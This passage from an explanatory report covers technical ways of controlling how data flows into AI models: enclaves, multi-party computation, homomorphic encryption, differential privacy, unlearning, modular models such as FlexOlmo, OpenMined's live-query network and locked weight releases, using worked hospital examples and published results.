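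2. When a program loads into the enclave, the processor computes a short fingerprint of its code. Changing one line gives a completely different fingerprint.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the fingerprint and an encryption key that the enclave has just created. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old statement.
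4. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. If they match, it encrypts the scans so that only this enclave can open them.

The scans can now sit on the developer's machine without the developer reading them. The developer can still refuse to run the approved program, but if it swaps in another one, the fingerprint changes and the hospital doesn't send the scans. The developer can load its weights in the same way, so the hospital doesn't see those either.

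The developer receives whatever the approved program outputs. Both sides have to trust the manufacturer and the program, because attestation proves which program is running, not that the program is harmless. The program can leak data through a bug, its timing, or its pattern of memory use, and an operator with physical access can attack the chip directly.

Enclaves slow models down only slightly. In 2025, Marcin Chrapek and his co-authors ran Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters inside protected Intel processors. Throughput was less than 10% lower than on unprotected processors, and delays were less than 20% longer. On Nvidia's H100 accelerators, protection reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, with smaller reductions for larger batches and longer inputs. The overhead may be higher for a trillion-parameter model, which needs many chips, because the traffic between them must also be protected.

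### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

*Secure multi-party computation* removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. Several parties compute an answer from their combined data, and none of them sees another's data.

Suppose three hospitals have treated 12, 7 and 20 patients with a rare tumour and want the total without revealing their own counts. They do all their arithmetic modulo 100, which means they keep only the last two digits. Each hospital splits its count into three *shares*. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to the count. Hospital A picks 35 and 81, so its third share has to be 96, because 35 + 81 + 96 = 212, which leaves 12. Each hospital keeps one share and sends the other two out:

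| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 35 | 81 | 96 | 12 |
| B's count | 64 | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| C's count | 50 | 93 | 77 | 20 |
| Each hospital's total | 49 | 92 | 98 | 39 |

Each hospital adds the shares in its column and announces the result. The results are 49, 92 and 98, which add up to 239, so the total is 39 modulo 100. B has received only 81 from A, which is equally likely whether A's count is 12 or 90. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, because with a modulus of 100 the hospitals would read 139 patients as 39.

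The scheme hides the inputs, but participants can still infer something about them from the total. A knows that its own count is 12, so it learns that B and C have 27 between them. If B tells A its count, A can work out C's. Any protocol that gives A the total would allow this. The basic scheme also does not stop a hospital from entering a false count, though more elaborate versions can detect a participant who tampers with the shares later.

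Hospitals can use the same trick to hide their updates in federated learning, so that the developer sees only the sum. Running a whole neural network this way is much harder, because the hospitals can add shared numbers without communicating but have to exchange messages to multiply them safely, and a large model does billions of multiplications for every token. If A, B and C hold shares $x_1, x_2, x_3$ of one number and $y_1, y_2, y_3$ of another, the product contains terms such as $x_1 y_2$, which no hospital can compute alone because A holds $x_1$ and B holds $y_2$.

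The figures for large models are a few years old but give an idea of how slow these systems are. In 2023, a three-party system called PUMA took around five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. SIGMA, a two-party system from 2024 that used graphics processors, ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 44 seconds, not counting a separate preparation phase. An ordinary accelerator produces a token from a model of that size in well under a second.

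### Computing on encrypted data

With *homomorphic encryption*, a single party can do the whole computation on data it can't read. A toy version again works modulo 100. The hospital wants an outside company to add 12 and 7. It hides each number by adding a secret random number to it, 45 to the first and 88 to the second, and sends 57 and 95. The company adds these and returns 52, without learning either original number. The hospital subtracts its two secrets, which add up to 33, and gets 19.

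Practical schemes have to multiply as well as add, and they mix a small random error into each encrypted number. Every operation increases the error, and multiplication increases it fastest. If the error grows too large, the hospital can't decrypt the answer, so a program that does many multiplications in a row must periodically run a computationally intensive step to shrink it. According to Trask and colleagues, homomorphic encryption generally needs more computation than multi-party methods but far fewer messages.

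Computing on encrypted data would suit a hospital that wants a hosted model to read its scans. The developer sees only encrypted scans and an encrypted result, and the hospital alone has the key. The hospital doesn't have to trust the developer's staff or hardware with its patients' privacy, but it needs to keep the key safe and get separate proof that the developer ran the promised model rather than a cheaper one.

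The difficulty is that computing on encrypted data is slow. THOR, a system presented in 2025, took ten minutes on one graphics processor to process 128 tokens of text with BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. *Cachemir* (2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, also on a graphics processor. At that rate, a 500-token report on a scan would take nearly 14 hours. If the same hardware produced 50 tokens a second without encryption, the encrypted version would be about 5,000 times slower.

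One way to save time is to encrypt less. Hall and colleagues tested this on tiny images of handwritten digits. The data owner ran the first layers of a neural network on its own machine, then encrypted the intermediate numbers and sent them to the model's owner, who ran the rest. When the data owner ran more of the layers, the time fell from 4.17 seconds to 0.097 seconds and the encrypted message shrank by about half. But the data owner needs a readable copy of every layer it runs, so the model's owner has to reveal more of the model to gain speed this way.

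Trask and colleagues predict that as these tools mature, companies will find it harder to claim that they need a copy of the data to provide a service. A developer can still make that claim if the alternative is homomorphic encryption, with its 5,000-fold overhead, but the claim is much weaker if the developer could use an enclave, which adds 4% to 8%.

### Differential privacy

None of these methods stops the answer itself from revealing information about a patient. If the three hospitals publish their total of 39, and someone then asks for the total excluding a particular 52-year-old from a particular village, an answer of 38 reveals that this person has the tumour, even though neither total does so alone.

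*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise, so that the published answer would be almost as likely if any one patient had been missing from the data. Formally, take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one patient. A method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers $S$,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, no answer can be more than $e^{0.5}$ (about 1.65) times as likely with a patient's data included as without it.

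For a count, adding noise from a Laplace distribution is enough. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is the *sensitivity*, the most that one patient can change the answer, divided by $\varepsilon$. One patient changes the total by 1, so the scale is 1/0.5 = 2, and the standard deviation is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8. The published figure will be within 6 of the true total about 95% of the time. The hospitals might publish 41, for example. The probability density at 41 is 0.092 if the true total is 39 and 0.056 if it is 38. These densities differ by the permitted ratio of 1.65, so somebody who sees 41 learns very little about whether one person is in the data.

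The sensitivity is 1 only if each patient appears once. If all three hospitals might have counted the same person, the sensitivity is 3 and the noise must be three times as large.

Each additional answer weakens this protection, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. After ten answers they sum to 5, and the permitted ratio is about 148. After 100 answers they sum to 50, and the guarantee is practically worthless. An attacker who gets 100 independently noisy versions of the total can average them, which cuts the standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.28. Rounding that average to the nearest whole number gives 39 about 92% of the time.

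The hospitals can save the first noisy answer and return it whenever somebody repeats the question. But people can ask for the men and the women separately, or for each age group, and add up the answers. A strict system therefore sets a total *privacy budget* and stops answering when the budget runs out. If the hospitals wanted to answer 100 questions within a total of 0.5, each answer would get an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 and noise with a standard deviation of about 283. That much noise would be tolerable in a count of a million people but would make a count of 39 useless. Small groups, such as patients with rare diseases, gain least from the method because the noise is so large relative to their counts.

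Flow governance also applies to the budget. If the hospital uses it all on one developer's questions, it can't answer a university's questions next year without accepting weaker protection for its patients.

### Answers that carry the data out

The recipient of an answer holds a copy of it, so the copy problem fully applies to the answer. An insurer that learns the total of 39 can use it to set premiums, and the hospitals can't take it back. Zhu and Castro Fernandez describe every data flow as a function applied to data. In their scheme, an ordinary copy is the case where the function returns its input unchanged. They also note that the function limits the purposes the data can serve but doesn't determine them exactly.

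A trained model has many more other uses than a count does, and it may contain the data it was trained on. UK Biobank's committee sees a reasonable prospect that somebody could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. The 400 MB tumour detector has room for four of the hospital's 100 MB scans at full size, or for a 40 KB thumbnail of each of the 10,000 scans if somebody wrote a training program to hide them there. Our developer's trillion-parameter model is as big as the whole collection of scans. Ordinary training would retain much less than this, but a person checking the output would see millions of numbers in either case.

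Differential privacy can limit what a model retains. During training, the program caps how far any one scan can shift the weights, then adds noise to each update. This makes the model less accurate. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch this way, with an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. Google found it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee applied to each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person, so a person who appeared in many passages got less protection. The hospital would have to set the guarantee per patient, especially if some patients had several scans.

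Alternatively, the hospital could keep the trained model inside its own environment and let the developer take away only test results. This protects patients much better, but the developer can't sell the model to anyone else, so it may want a lower price or turn down the deal.

Whichever method they choose, somebody has to decide which programs may run. Encryption doesn't help with this, because an enclave or an encrypted computation will run a harmful program just as it would a good one. A hospital can review a short script that counts tumours, but a training program may depend on hundreds of thousands of lines of other people's code, and few hospitals employ anyone who could find a leak in it. The developer may also refuse to show its code to a customer that works with its competitors. The hospital and the developer could appoint an outside reviewer, who would see the code but not the scans,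 and use attestation to confirm that the approved version is the one that runs. This removes much of the recursive oversight problem, because the reviewer can't misuse the scans directly, but a careless or dishonest reviewer could still approve a program that leaks them.

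## Building AI systems from which a data source can withdraw

A hospital might let a developer leave with a tumour detector trained on its scans. It may later want to withdraw the scans' contribution to the model, or to let radiologists keep benefiting from it but not insurers. Either would require a model that keeps what it learned from the hospital separate from everything else, which ordinary training doesn't do.

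### The addition problem

OpenMined uses two sums, 1 + 6 = 7 and 2 + 5 = 7, to explain why it is hard to remove one source's data from a trained model. Someone who sees only the 7 can't tell which numbers were added. Training is similar because each example adds a small correction to weights that all the examples share. If one hospital's scans raise a weight by 0.03 and another's lower it by 0.01, the finished model contains only the net change of 0.02.

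The developer could log every correction and later subtract the hospital's, but the result would differ from a model trained without the hospital's scans. Each correction depends on the weights at that moment, so the hospital's scans also altered later corrections. OpenMined estimates that the number of routes by which $n$ examples can affect $w$ weights over $t$ steps grows at least as fast as $(wn)^t$. With only 2 weights, 3 examples and 4 steps, $(wn)^t$ is already 1,296.

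The loss is less complete than the two sums make it look. A large model has billions of weights, which together can hold enough detail for it to reproduce some training passages word for word. But the record of which source contributed what is lost, so there is no easy way to take one source out.

The developer can always retrain the model without the source, but few developers would do this each time a source withdrew, because training takes so much computing power. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports using 512 high-end accelerators for three days to train a model with only 7 billion parameters.

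### Estimating a source's influence afterwards

An *influence function* estimates how an answer would change if training had left out one example, without repeating the training:

$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the answer in question and $L$ is the model's error. $\nabla L$ lists how fast the error changes as each weight changes, and $H$ describes how sharply the error curves. Suppose a model has two weights, and the lists are (3, −1) for our hospital's scan, (−2, 1) for another hospital's scan and (2, 1) for the answer. If we leave out $H$, multiplying each scan's list by the answer's list entry by entry and adding the results gives 5 for our scan and −3 for the other. Under this method, our scan counts as supporting the answer and the other as working against it.

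For a real model, $H$ has as many rows and columns as there are weights, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, but developers usually stop earlier.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the approximations find the right examples. They took facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" and trained one model with the sentences that supported them and one without. For facts that only the first model had learned, they used three influence methods to search for the supporting sentences. At best, 35% of the top ten results mentioned both halves of the fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26%. The methods did better on some points of grammar, with up to 86% for one construction.

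Most of the other results were still related to the fact. With one method on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten results mentioned only one half of it, such as Paris without France. Such a sentence may have helped the model, but it's hard to say how much its owner should be paid. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. Their models were small, but they cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which supporting documents reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

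Duplicates can also make the scores misleading. If two newspapers print the same fact, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both may get a score near zero although the model needed one of them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists such redundancy among the effects that influence functions may miss. Checking the scores also takes a lot of computation. The same study used 270 retrained models to validate its method on a model with 67 million parameters. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing 50 examples, because the result of each removal varies with the randomness of training.

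In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) call attribution for language models "still largely unsolved" and add that people would first have to agree on what needs attribution. For example, nobody expects a citation for "grass is green", but a newspaper expects one for a story it was first to report.

### Unlearning

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove a source's influence from a trained model. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term for methods that leave a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. They argue that many methods called unlearning only stop the model from outputting what it has learned.

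A common method changes the model's weights so that it predicts the unwanted text worse, while keeping its other behaviour steady. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tried this on a model with 6 billion parameters. Accuracy on the text it was supposed to forget fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. After one round of training on that text, accuracy returned to about 77%.

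This test is harsh, because someone who has the forgotten text can teach it to any model and hardly needs the unlearned one. More worryingly, training on unrelated text also restored some of the knowledge, though more slowly. A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for another purpose could therefore recover a hospital's data by accident. Xu and colleagues also found that a long series of removal requests often damaged skills the model was meant to keep. A developer with hundreds of sources should expect such a series.

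Forgetting can also fail when the developer compresses the model by rounding its weights. Unlearning typically changes each weight so little that rounding can erase the change. For a model with 8 billion parameters, *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports a change of about 0.000001 per weight, whereas rounding to 4 bits moves weights in steps of about 0.00084. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that rounding restored over 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings. Khan (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods and found none that met all three goals of forgetting well, keeping the model useful and surviving 4-bit rounding.

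With newer methods, forgetting may survive compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method's forgetting survives rounding the model's weights to either 4 or 8 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports that forgetting mostly held, although a measure of remembered facts from news articles rose by 9 points after rounding. In both cases, the inventors tested their own method. Surviving compression also doesn't show that the data is gone, because someone who holds the model may still be able to recover the data by retraining it.

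### One model per source

Because removing a source afterwards is so unreliable, developers can instead keep sources separate from the start. OpenMined suggests adding less and *concatenating* more, which means putting items side by side, so that 1 and 6 stay "1, 6" instead of becoming 7. Sources would still share general abilities that nobody owns, such as English grammar, and developers would separate only what is specific to each source.

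In PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), an older design, each source trains a separate model, called a teacher, on only its own data. A coordinator sends a question to all the teachers, counts their votes for each answer, adds random noise to each count and returns the answer with the highest noisy count. The noise provides differential privacy, so the result reveals little about any one person in the data.

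Suppose five hospitals vote on a scan. Four, including ours, vote "tumour" and one votes "no tumour". The coordinator adds noise to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1. If the noise is −0.7 for "tumour" and +0.4 for "no tumour", the totals are 3.3 and 1.4, so the answer is "tumour". Noise from this distribution would overturn a vote of 4 to 1 about 6% of the time.

If our hospital withdraws, the coordinator stops asking its teacher and nobody has to retrain anything. The vote becomes 3 to 1, and the noise now overturns it about 14% of the time. A withdrawal matters more in a close vote. With a 3–2 split, the noise already gave the minority's answer 28% of the time. If our hospital was in the majority, its withdrawal leaves a tie, and either answer is equally likely. With 250 hospitals voting 200 to 50, the same noise would almost never change the result, and neither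 would one withdrawal.

The noise makes attribution harder. The coordinator can tell a radiologist which hospitals took part, but if it also reveals how each one voted, the noise no longer protects anybody.

Each vote also uses up some of the privacy budget, so the teachers can vote only a limited number of times. In PATE's usual form, they label a limited set of public scans, and the developer trains a *student* model on those labels and releases only the student. If our hospital withdraws the next day, the student doesn't change. It reveals little about any patient, but the hospital has no control over it, and whoever holds it can use it for any purpose, including the insurer's.

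### Text that stays outside the model

*Retrieval* keeps a source's text in a database and lets the model read it when a question arrives. The operator cuts documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question to numbers in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model. The operator removes a source by deleting its passages. Attribution is also fairly simple, because the operator knows which passages the model received, though not how much each one affected the answer.

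Deletion works only if the model hasn't also trained on the same text and the operator can find every copy. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* that an organisation may be unable to list all its copies, indexes and caches. They describe a support worker who corrects an AI assistant's reply to a customer in hardship. The company logs the correction, adds it to a database of good examples, uses it to train an add-on for the model and then builds that add-on into the next assistant. The company could easily delete the database entry, but deleting the add-on would also remove what every other worker taught it. Once the add-on is built into the next assistant, deleting the original correction may have no effect on that assistant.

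Retrieval works better for the hospital's written reports than for its scans. A model can look up a description of a rare tumour, but it learns to recognise one in an image mostly through training.

Retrieval may also not bring a publisher readers, because people who get a good answer may not follow the link, as Wührl and colleagues note.

### FlexOlmo's removable modules

Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, built FlexOlmo so that each data owner could train part of a language model without sharing its data. FlexOlmo is a *mixture of experts*, a model in which each layer contains several alternative modules, and a *router* chooses which of them process each token. A layer's output is

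$$y=\sum_{i\in \text{top } k} p_i(x)\,M_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $M_i$ is module $i$ and $p_i$ is the weight that the router gives it. If the router gives the public module a weight of 0.6 and the hospital's module 0.4, and they return 10 and 20, the result is 14. Without the hospital's module, the public module gets all the weight and the result is 10.

Modules trained separately don't automatically work together. Shi and colleagues solved this as follows:

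1. Ai2 trains a public model with 7 billion parameters and gives it to every owner.
2. Each owner adds a second module to every layer, starting as a copy of the public one.
3. The owner trains only its new modules and their entry in the router. The public modules and the layers that all owners share stay fixed, so every owner's modules learn to work with the same partner.
4. Ai2 puts all the modules and router entries into one model.

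When data owners trained their modules without a fixed module alongside, a version with four modules per layer averaged 38.8 on the tests, compared with 46.7 for the full training method.

The final model had 37 billion parameters and combined the public part with parts from seven simulated data owners. Ai2 used news, fiction, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts to stand in for private collections.

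| Tests | Public model alone | With all modules |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The average rose by 24%. The paper's abstract gives 41%, which doesn't follow from these figures. When Ai2 left out the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks.

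The four-module version, which kept the data apart, scored 47.8 after some extra tuning of the router. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the pooled data scored slightly lower (46.3) with the same amount of computing, and moderately higher (51.5) with twice as much.

Shi and colleagues guarantee that removing an owner's module removes its data completely. The guarantee holds for the basic recipe because no owner changes anyone else's weights. The extra tuning weakens it slightly because it adjusts all the router entries together, which could leave a trace of one owner's data in another's entry. An owner who wants the strict guarantee can insist on the model without this tuning, which averaged 51.3, compared with 52.4 for the tuned model.

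A module can also leak its owner's data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and checked whether the models could continue the text almost word for word. A model trained on the collection reproduced 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo 0.7%, and the public model, which was not trained on them, 0.1%. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data. *MetaMoE* (2026) adds that FlexOlmo's router discloses an average of the numbers that represent an owner's documents, from which an outsider could infer roughly what the documents are about.

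### Later modular models

Later projects have made the modules smaller and more capable, but not all of them keep FlexOlmo's guarantee. *FlexMoRE* (2026), from a Danish project, replaces most of the full-size modules with compact approximations. Its best configuration beat a comparable model with full-size modules, with less than a third of the parameters, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026).

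FlexOlmo's method stops working in the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Ai2's *Train separately, merge together* reports that reinforcement learning made no progress while the shared layers stayed fixed. Ai2's newer method, BAR, lets each owner change those layers and then averages the owners' versions. BAR scored 49.1, compared with 47.8 for repeating only the later stages on all the data and 50.5 for a fuller retraining.

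But averaging brings back the addition problem. With four owners, each one's version of a shared layer makes up a quarter of the average, and switching off an owner's module leaves that quarter in place. If the operator had kept everyone's separate versions, it could recompute the average without the departed owner's, but would then have to retrain the router. This would still take far less computation than starting again, but users could no longer exclude an owner's data for each question.

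*EMO* (2026) trains a model on pooled data and lets its modules specialise by subject. An operator might switch off the medical modules, but this would not let one hospital withdraw, because those modules contain what the model learned from every medical source.

### Who holds the parts

FlexOlmo's combined weights are on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. If an owner withdraws, Ai2 can publish a new version without that owner's module, but people who have the old version can keep using it, like the insurer that sets a hospital's switch to 1. The Danish project wants users to download the modules they need and run them on their own hardware. This would be convenient and private for users, but owners couldn't stop them from using modules they had already downloaded. Owners also can't enforce a withdrawal from a retrieval database if one company holds all the text, or from PATE if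 one company holds all the teachers.

Keeping each source's contribution in a separate part of the model is still useful when the developer holding the model is honest. A developer that has trained on a hospital's scans in the ordinary way can't fully honour a request to withdraw them without retraining. With FlexOlmo, it can remove the part trained on the scans in minutes, which makes it realistic for a contract to require this. To have control even if the developer refuses, the hospital must keep its part of the system and answer each question itself.

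### Asking each source live

OpenMined's *What Is "Network Sourced" AI?* proposes a system of this kind, in which AI models consult many private collections and each owner decides what to release. The essay compares this to a chemist adding a liquid drop by drop. A hospital might release a conclusion from its scans without releasing the scans. OpenMined's Syft Protocol is meant to handle the requests. If a radiologist asks about a rare tumour, it would work roughly like this:

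1. The hospital has already indexed its reports on its own machine.
2. The radiologist chooses which sources to ask, and the question goes only to them.
3. The hospital's machine applies the hospital's rules. They can depend on who is asking, how many questions that person has already sent and whether they have paid. A member of staff can review difficult requests.
4. If the rules allow it, the machine releases something, perhaps a passage or a short answer from a model running at the hospital. A filter can remove private details first.
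5. The radiologist's system puts the answers side by side, each with its source's name, and a language model can turn them into a single reply. If the answers are too sensitive to send to an outside model, a secure enclave can combine them.

The hospital's machine rejects the insurer's requests, and the insurer can't change the rule because it doesn't have the file that contains it. The hospital can withdraw by no longer answering requests. This arrangement meets both of OpenMined's conditions for attribution-based control, as long as the hospital can verify who is asking.

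OpenMined says that the protocol already exists, but that the network will eventually need standards bodies and rating systems. It also says that somebody still has to work out what kinds of insight a source can safely release. This is a large gap for a hospital, which has to decide what is safe to release for every request.

### Keeping the answers

The protocol doesn't stop the radiologist's system from storing answers, so a source that withdraws can refuse only future questions. Withdrawal therefore protects a newspaper's coverage of tomorrow's election quite well, but not a fact that stays true for years and that the system has already stored.

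A requester might store answers to save money. TollBit's experiment showed that chatbots already reuse stored web pages, and a live source would lose income and control if requesters did the same with its answers. A requester could also train a model on the answers. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1. If the hospital allows each account 100 questions a day, collecting that many answers would take one account about 22 years, but a hundred accounts could do it in 80 days.

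Passages are the riskiest thing for the hospital to release, because a requester who asks enough questions can collect the original documents. The hospital can make this harder with short answers, fees and identity checks. It could also send answers only to a program in an enclave that deletes them after writing a reply, but the user still keeps the reply.

The questions also create a privacy risk, because if the radiologist describes a patient to ten hospitals, ten more organisations learn about that patient. To avoid this, the sources would need to process questions without reading them, or the radiologist would have to ask about the disease without describing the patient.

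### Delay, availability and payment

Retrieval and voting work well when the sources run on distant machines, because each source has to respond only once per question. FlexOlmo is less suited to this because its modules sit in all 32 layers, and the model passes through every layer for each token it writes. If each layer had to wait 20 milliseconds for a module on another machine, one token would take 0.64 seconds and a 500-token report more than five minutes. The sources could instead run complete models and combine only their final answers, but the modules would then no longer work together at each layer, which is how Shi and colleagues explain FlexOlmo's advantage over simpler ways of combining models.

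A system that waits for every source is only as fast as the slowest one. If each of ten sources has a 95% chance of answering within a second, all ten will answer in that time only 60% of the time. If each is online 99% of the time, all ten are online about 90% of the time. The system can answer without the missing sources, but it should tell the radiologist which ones are missing, since a missing hospital may be the only one that has had cases of the disease. Human review would add hours, so it suits research requests better than urgent diagnoses.

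Live answers make payment simpler in one respect, because the hospital can count the requests itself. But if ten sources each charge one cent per question, a million questions cost $100,000, so a requester will be tempted to reuse old answers or ask fewer sources. Paying only for useful answers would require measuring usefulness, which again raises the problem of estimating influence.

A new network also has little to offer its first members, because it starts with few sources for users and few paying users for sources. OpenMined's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI Through Attribution-Based Control* calls on governments to get the network started, as the American government did with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

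### OpenMined's evidence

The position paper's case rests on three hypotheses that OpenMined says still need testing:

- Privacy filters can separate general knowledge from knowledge specific to a source.
- The specific part can be divided by source.
- The divided parts can work together efficiently.

FlexOlmo is decent evidence for the last two hypotheses, at least for a handful of large collections on clearly different subjects. Five hospitals with similar scans would be a harder test, because a router would have little basis for choosing between them. FlexOlmo doesn't test the first hypothesis, because Ai2 decided in advance which data counted as public.

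The experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues suggests that a model's knowledge may not divide neatly by source. Removing the sentences that supported a set of facts lowered the share of those facts the model got right only from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia, and from 18.8% to 15.1% for another collection. Their filters may have missed some sentences, and a model can also guess well from related facts. Either way, withdrawing a source may change the model's answers very little.

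Most of the accuracy figures in the position paper come from MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. PATE reached 98.5% on it, against 99.2% without privacy. Another private method from 2016 fell from 98.3% to 90%, and a federated method from 2018 fell from 98.69% to 96.29% when the participants held different kinds of data. Recognising digits is so easy that these results are weak evidence of how a modern language model would perform. OpenMined's best evidence on language is RETRO, a retrieval model from 2022 that matched GPT-3 while using 7.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and better training has since allowed small models without retrieval to outperform it.

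### A million times more data

OpenMined claims that attribution-based control could unlock a million times more data for AI, comparing the 180 to 200 zettabytes that the world has digitised with training sets of hundreds of terabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the ratio is larger than OpenMined claims. The lower figure, 180 zettabytes, is a billion times the largest training set in Trask and Strahm's list (180 terabytes) and two billion times the 90 terabytes that OpenMined gives for Qwen2.5.

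For text, the ratio is far smaller. The position paper estimates that people write about 55 quadrillion tokens a year, roughly 3,500 times as many as the largest training sets contain. Even this estimate is shaky, because the paper puts all human writing at 150 trillion tokens a day but emails and instant messages, which are only part of that writing, at 1,850 trillion a day. The larger figure may be a total that built up over years.

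Counting bytes overstates how much text is available to train language models. Our hospital's 10,000 scans take up 1 TB, as much as 200 billion tokens of text at five bytes each. If each scan comes with a 500-token report, the reports take up only 25 MB, or 1/40,000 of the space the scans do. The scans are valuable for training a tumour detector but add almost nothing to a language model's training text. The world's total data also includes video, backups and many copies of the same files, and much of the private text is messages that few people would want a model to learn from.

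OpenMined expects most owners to support at least some uses if they could refuse the rest. That is plausible, but the position paper offers no survey or trial to show how many would join or what they would charge.

The argument also shifts between training on data and consulting it to answer a question. OpenMined starts from *scaling laws*, the finding that models improve predictably when they train on more data, and warns that public text is running out. Yet its live network deliberately keeps private data out of the shared weights. A model that consults ten hospitals about one patient may give a much better answer, but it has not trained on their data, so we can't use scaling laws to estimate how much the network would improve AI in general. That would depend on how often somebody's private files contain a good answer to a question. For a rare tumour, three similar cases at another hospital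 could be enough.

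## Releasing a copy with technical locks

A locked release is meant to combine the privacy of a downloaded model with the control of a hosted one. The hospital can run a copy on its own computers, but only in ways the developer allows.

### Encrypted weights and approved hardware

The developer can encrypt the weights and give the key only to a secure enclave. This relies on attestation, the processor's signed statement of which program it is running:

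1. The developer encrypts the 1 TB file and sends it to the hospital, which can store it but can't read it.
2. The hospital loads the developer's program into an enclave on its own machine, and the processor signs a statement identifying the program.
3. The developer checks the statement. If the program is the approved one, the developer sends the key in a form that only this enclave can open.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and analyses the scans. The hospital sees the results but not the weights, and the developer sees neither the scans nor the results.
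5. The key expires after, say, 30 days. Before then, the program asks for a renewal. If the developer refuses, the program erases the key and the hospital is left with an unreadable file.

The program can also enforce rules on use. In the model with a switch for each source, the insurer could set the hospital's switch to 1. To bypass the rules here, the insurer would have to change the program, and the developer would not release the key to a changed program. The program still needs a reliable way to verify who is asking, such as a digitally signed staff card. Otherwise, the insurer can type "radiologist" again.

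If keys expire after 30 days, a customer who breaks the contract on the first day can keep using the model for another 29. Hourly keys would let the developer cut off the customer almost at once, but an hour without internet would also stop a hospital's tumour detector. The program also can't rely on the machine's clock, because the operator can set it back, so it has to get the time from a source the operator doesn't control.

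The hospital gives up most of the freedom that comes with downloaded weights. It can't inspect the model, compress it or move it to cheaper chips, and it can fine-tune the model only if the program allows this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, don't count such releases as open-weight, because users can't run the full model independently. They expect hardware locking to help only in niche applications, since it needs specialised hardware and infrastructure that keeps up with constantly changing models. It may still suit a developer that licenses its model to 20 hospitals.

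The developer also no longer sees requests, as it would if it hosted the model, so it can't spot a customer collecting answers for distillation. It could have the program count requests, but a count alone won't distinguish a distiller from a busy hospital.

Sending the key is also risky. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could silently redirect the connection to a compromised machine, because the protocol checks a server's software but not its location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real systems, including the one Meta uses for private processing in WhatsApp. In a locked release, a redirected connection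 could deliver the developer's key to the wrong machine.

### Cheap physical attacks

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that people with access to a server could defeat its enclaves cheaply. Most of the attacks used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can monitor or interfere with the traffic between them.

| Attack | Equipment | Products affected | Makers' reply |
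|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel: outside the scope of its protection |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, indirectly Nvidia | Intel and AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
| Fabricked (2026) | None, software only | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD: firmware updates |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

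Earlier work estimated that an interposer set-up cost about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs from second-hand equipment with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an account that says the attack itself takes three minutes, although the attacker must also control the machine's operating system. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, needed one brief visit to install their device and could do the rest in software. Their $159 cost excludes research and assembly, but they have published the designs, which saves the next person most of the research.

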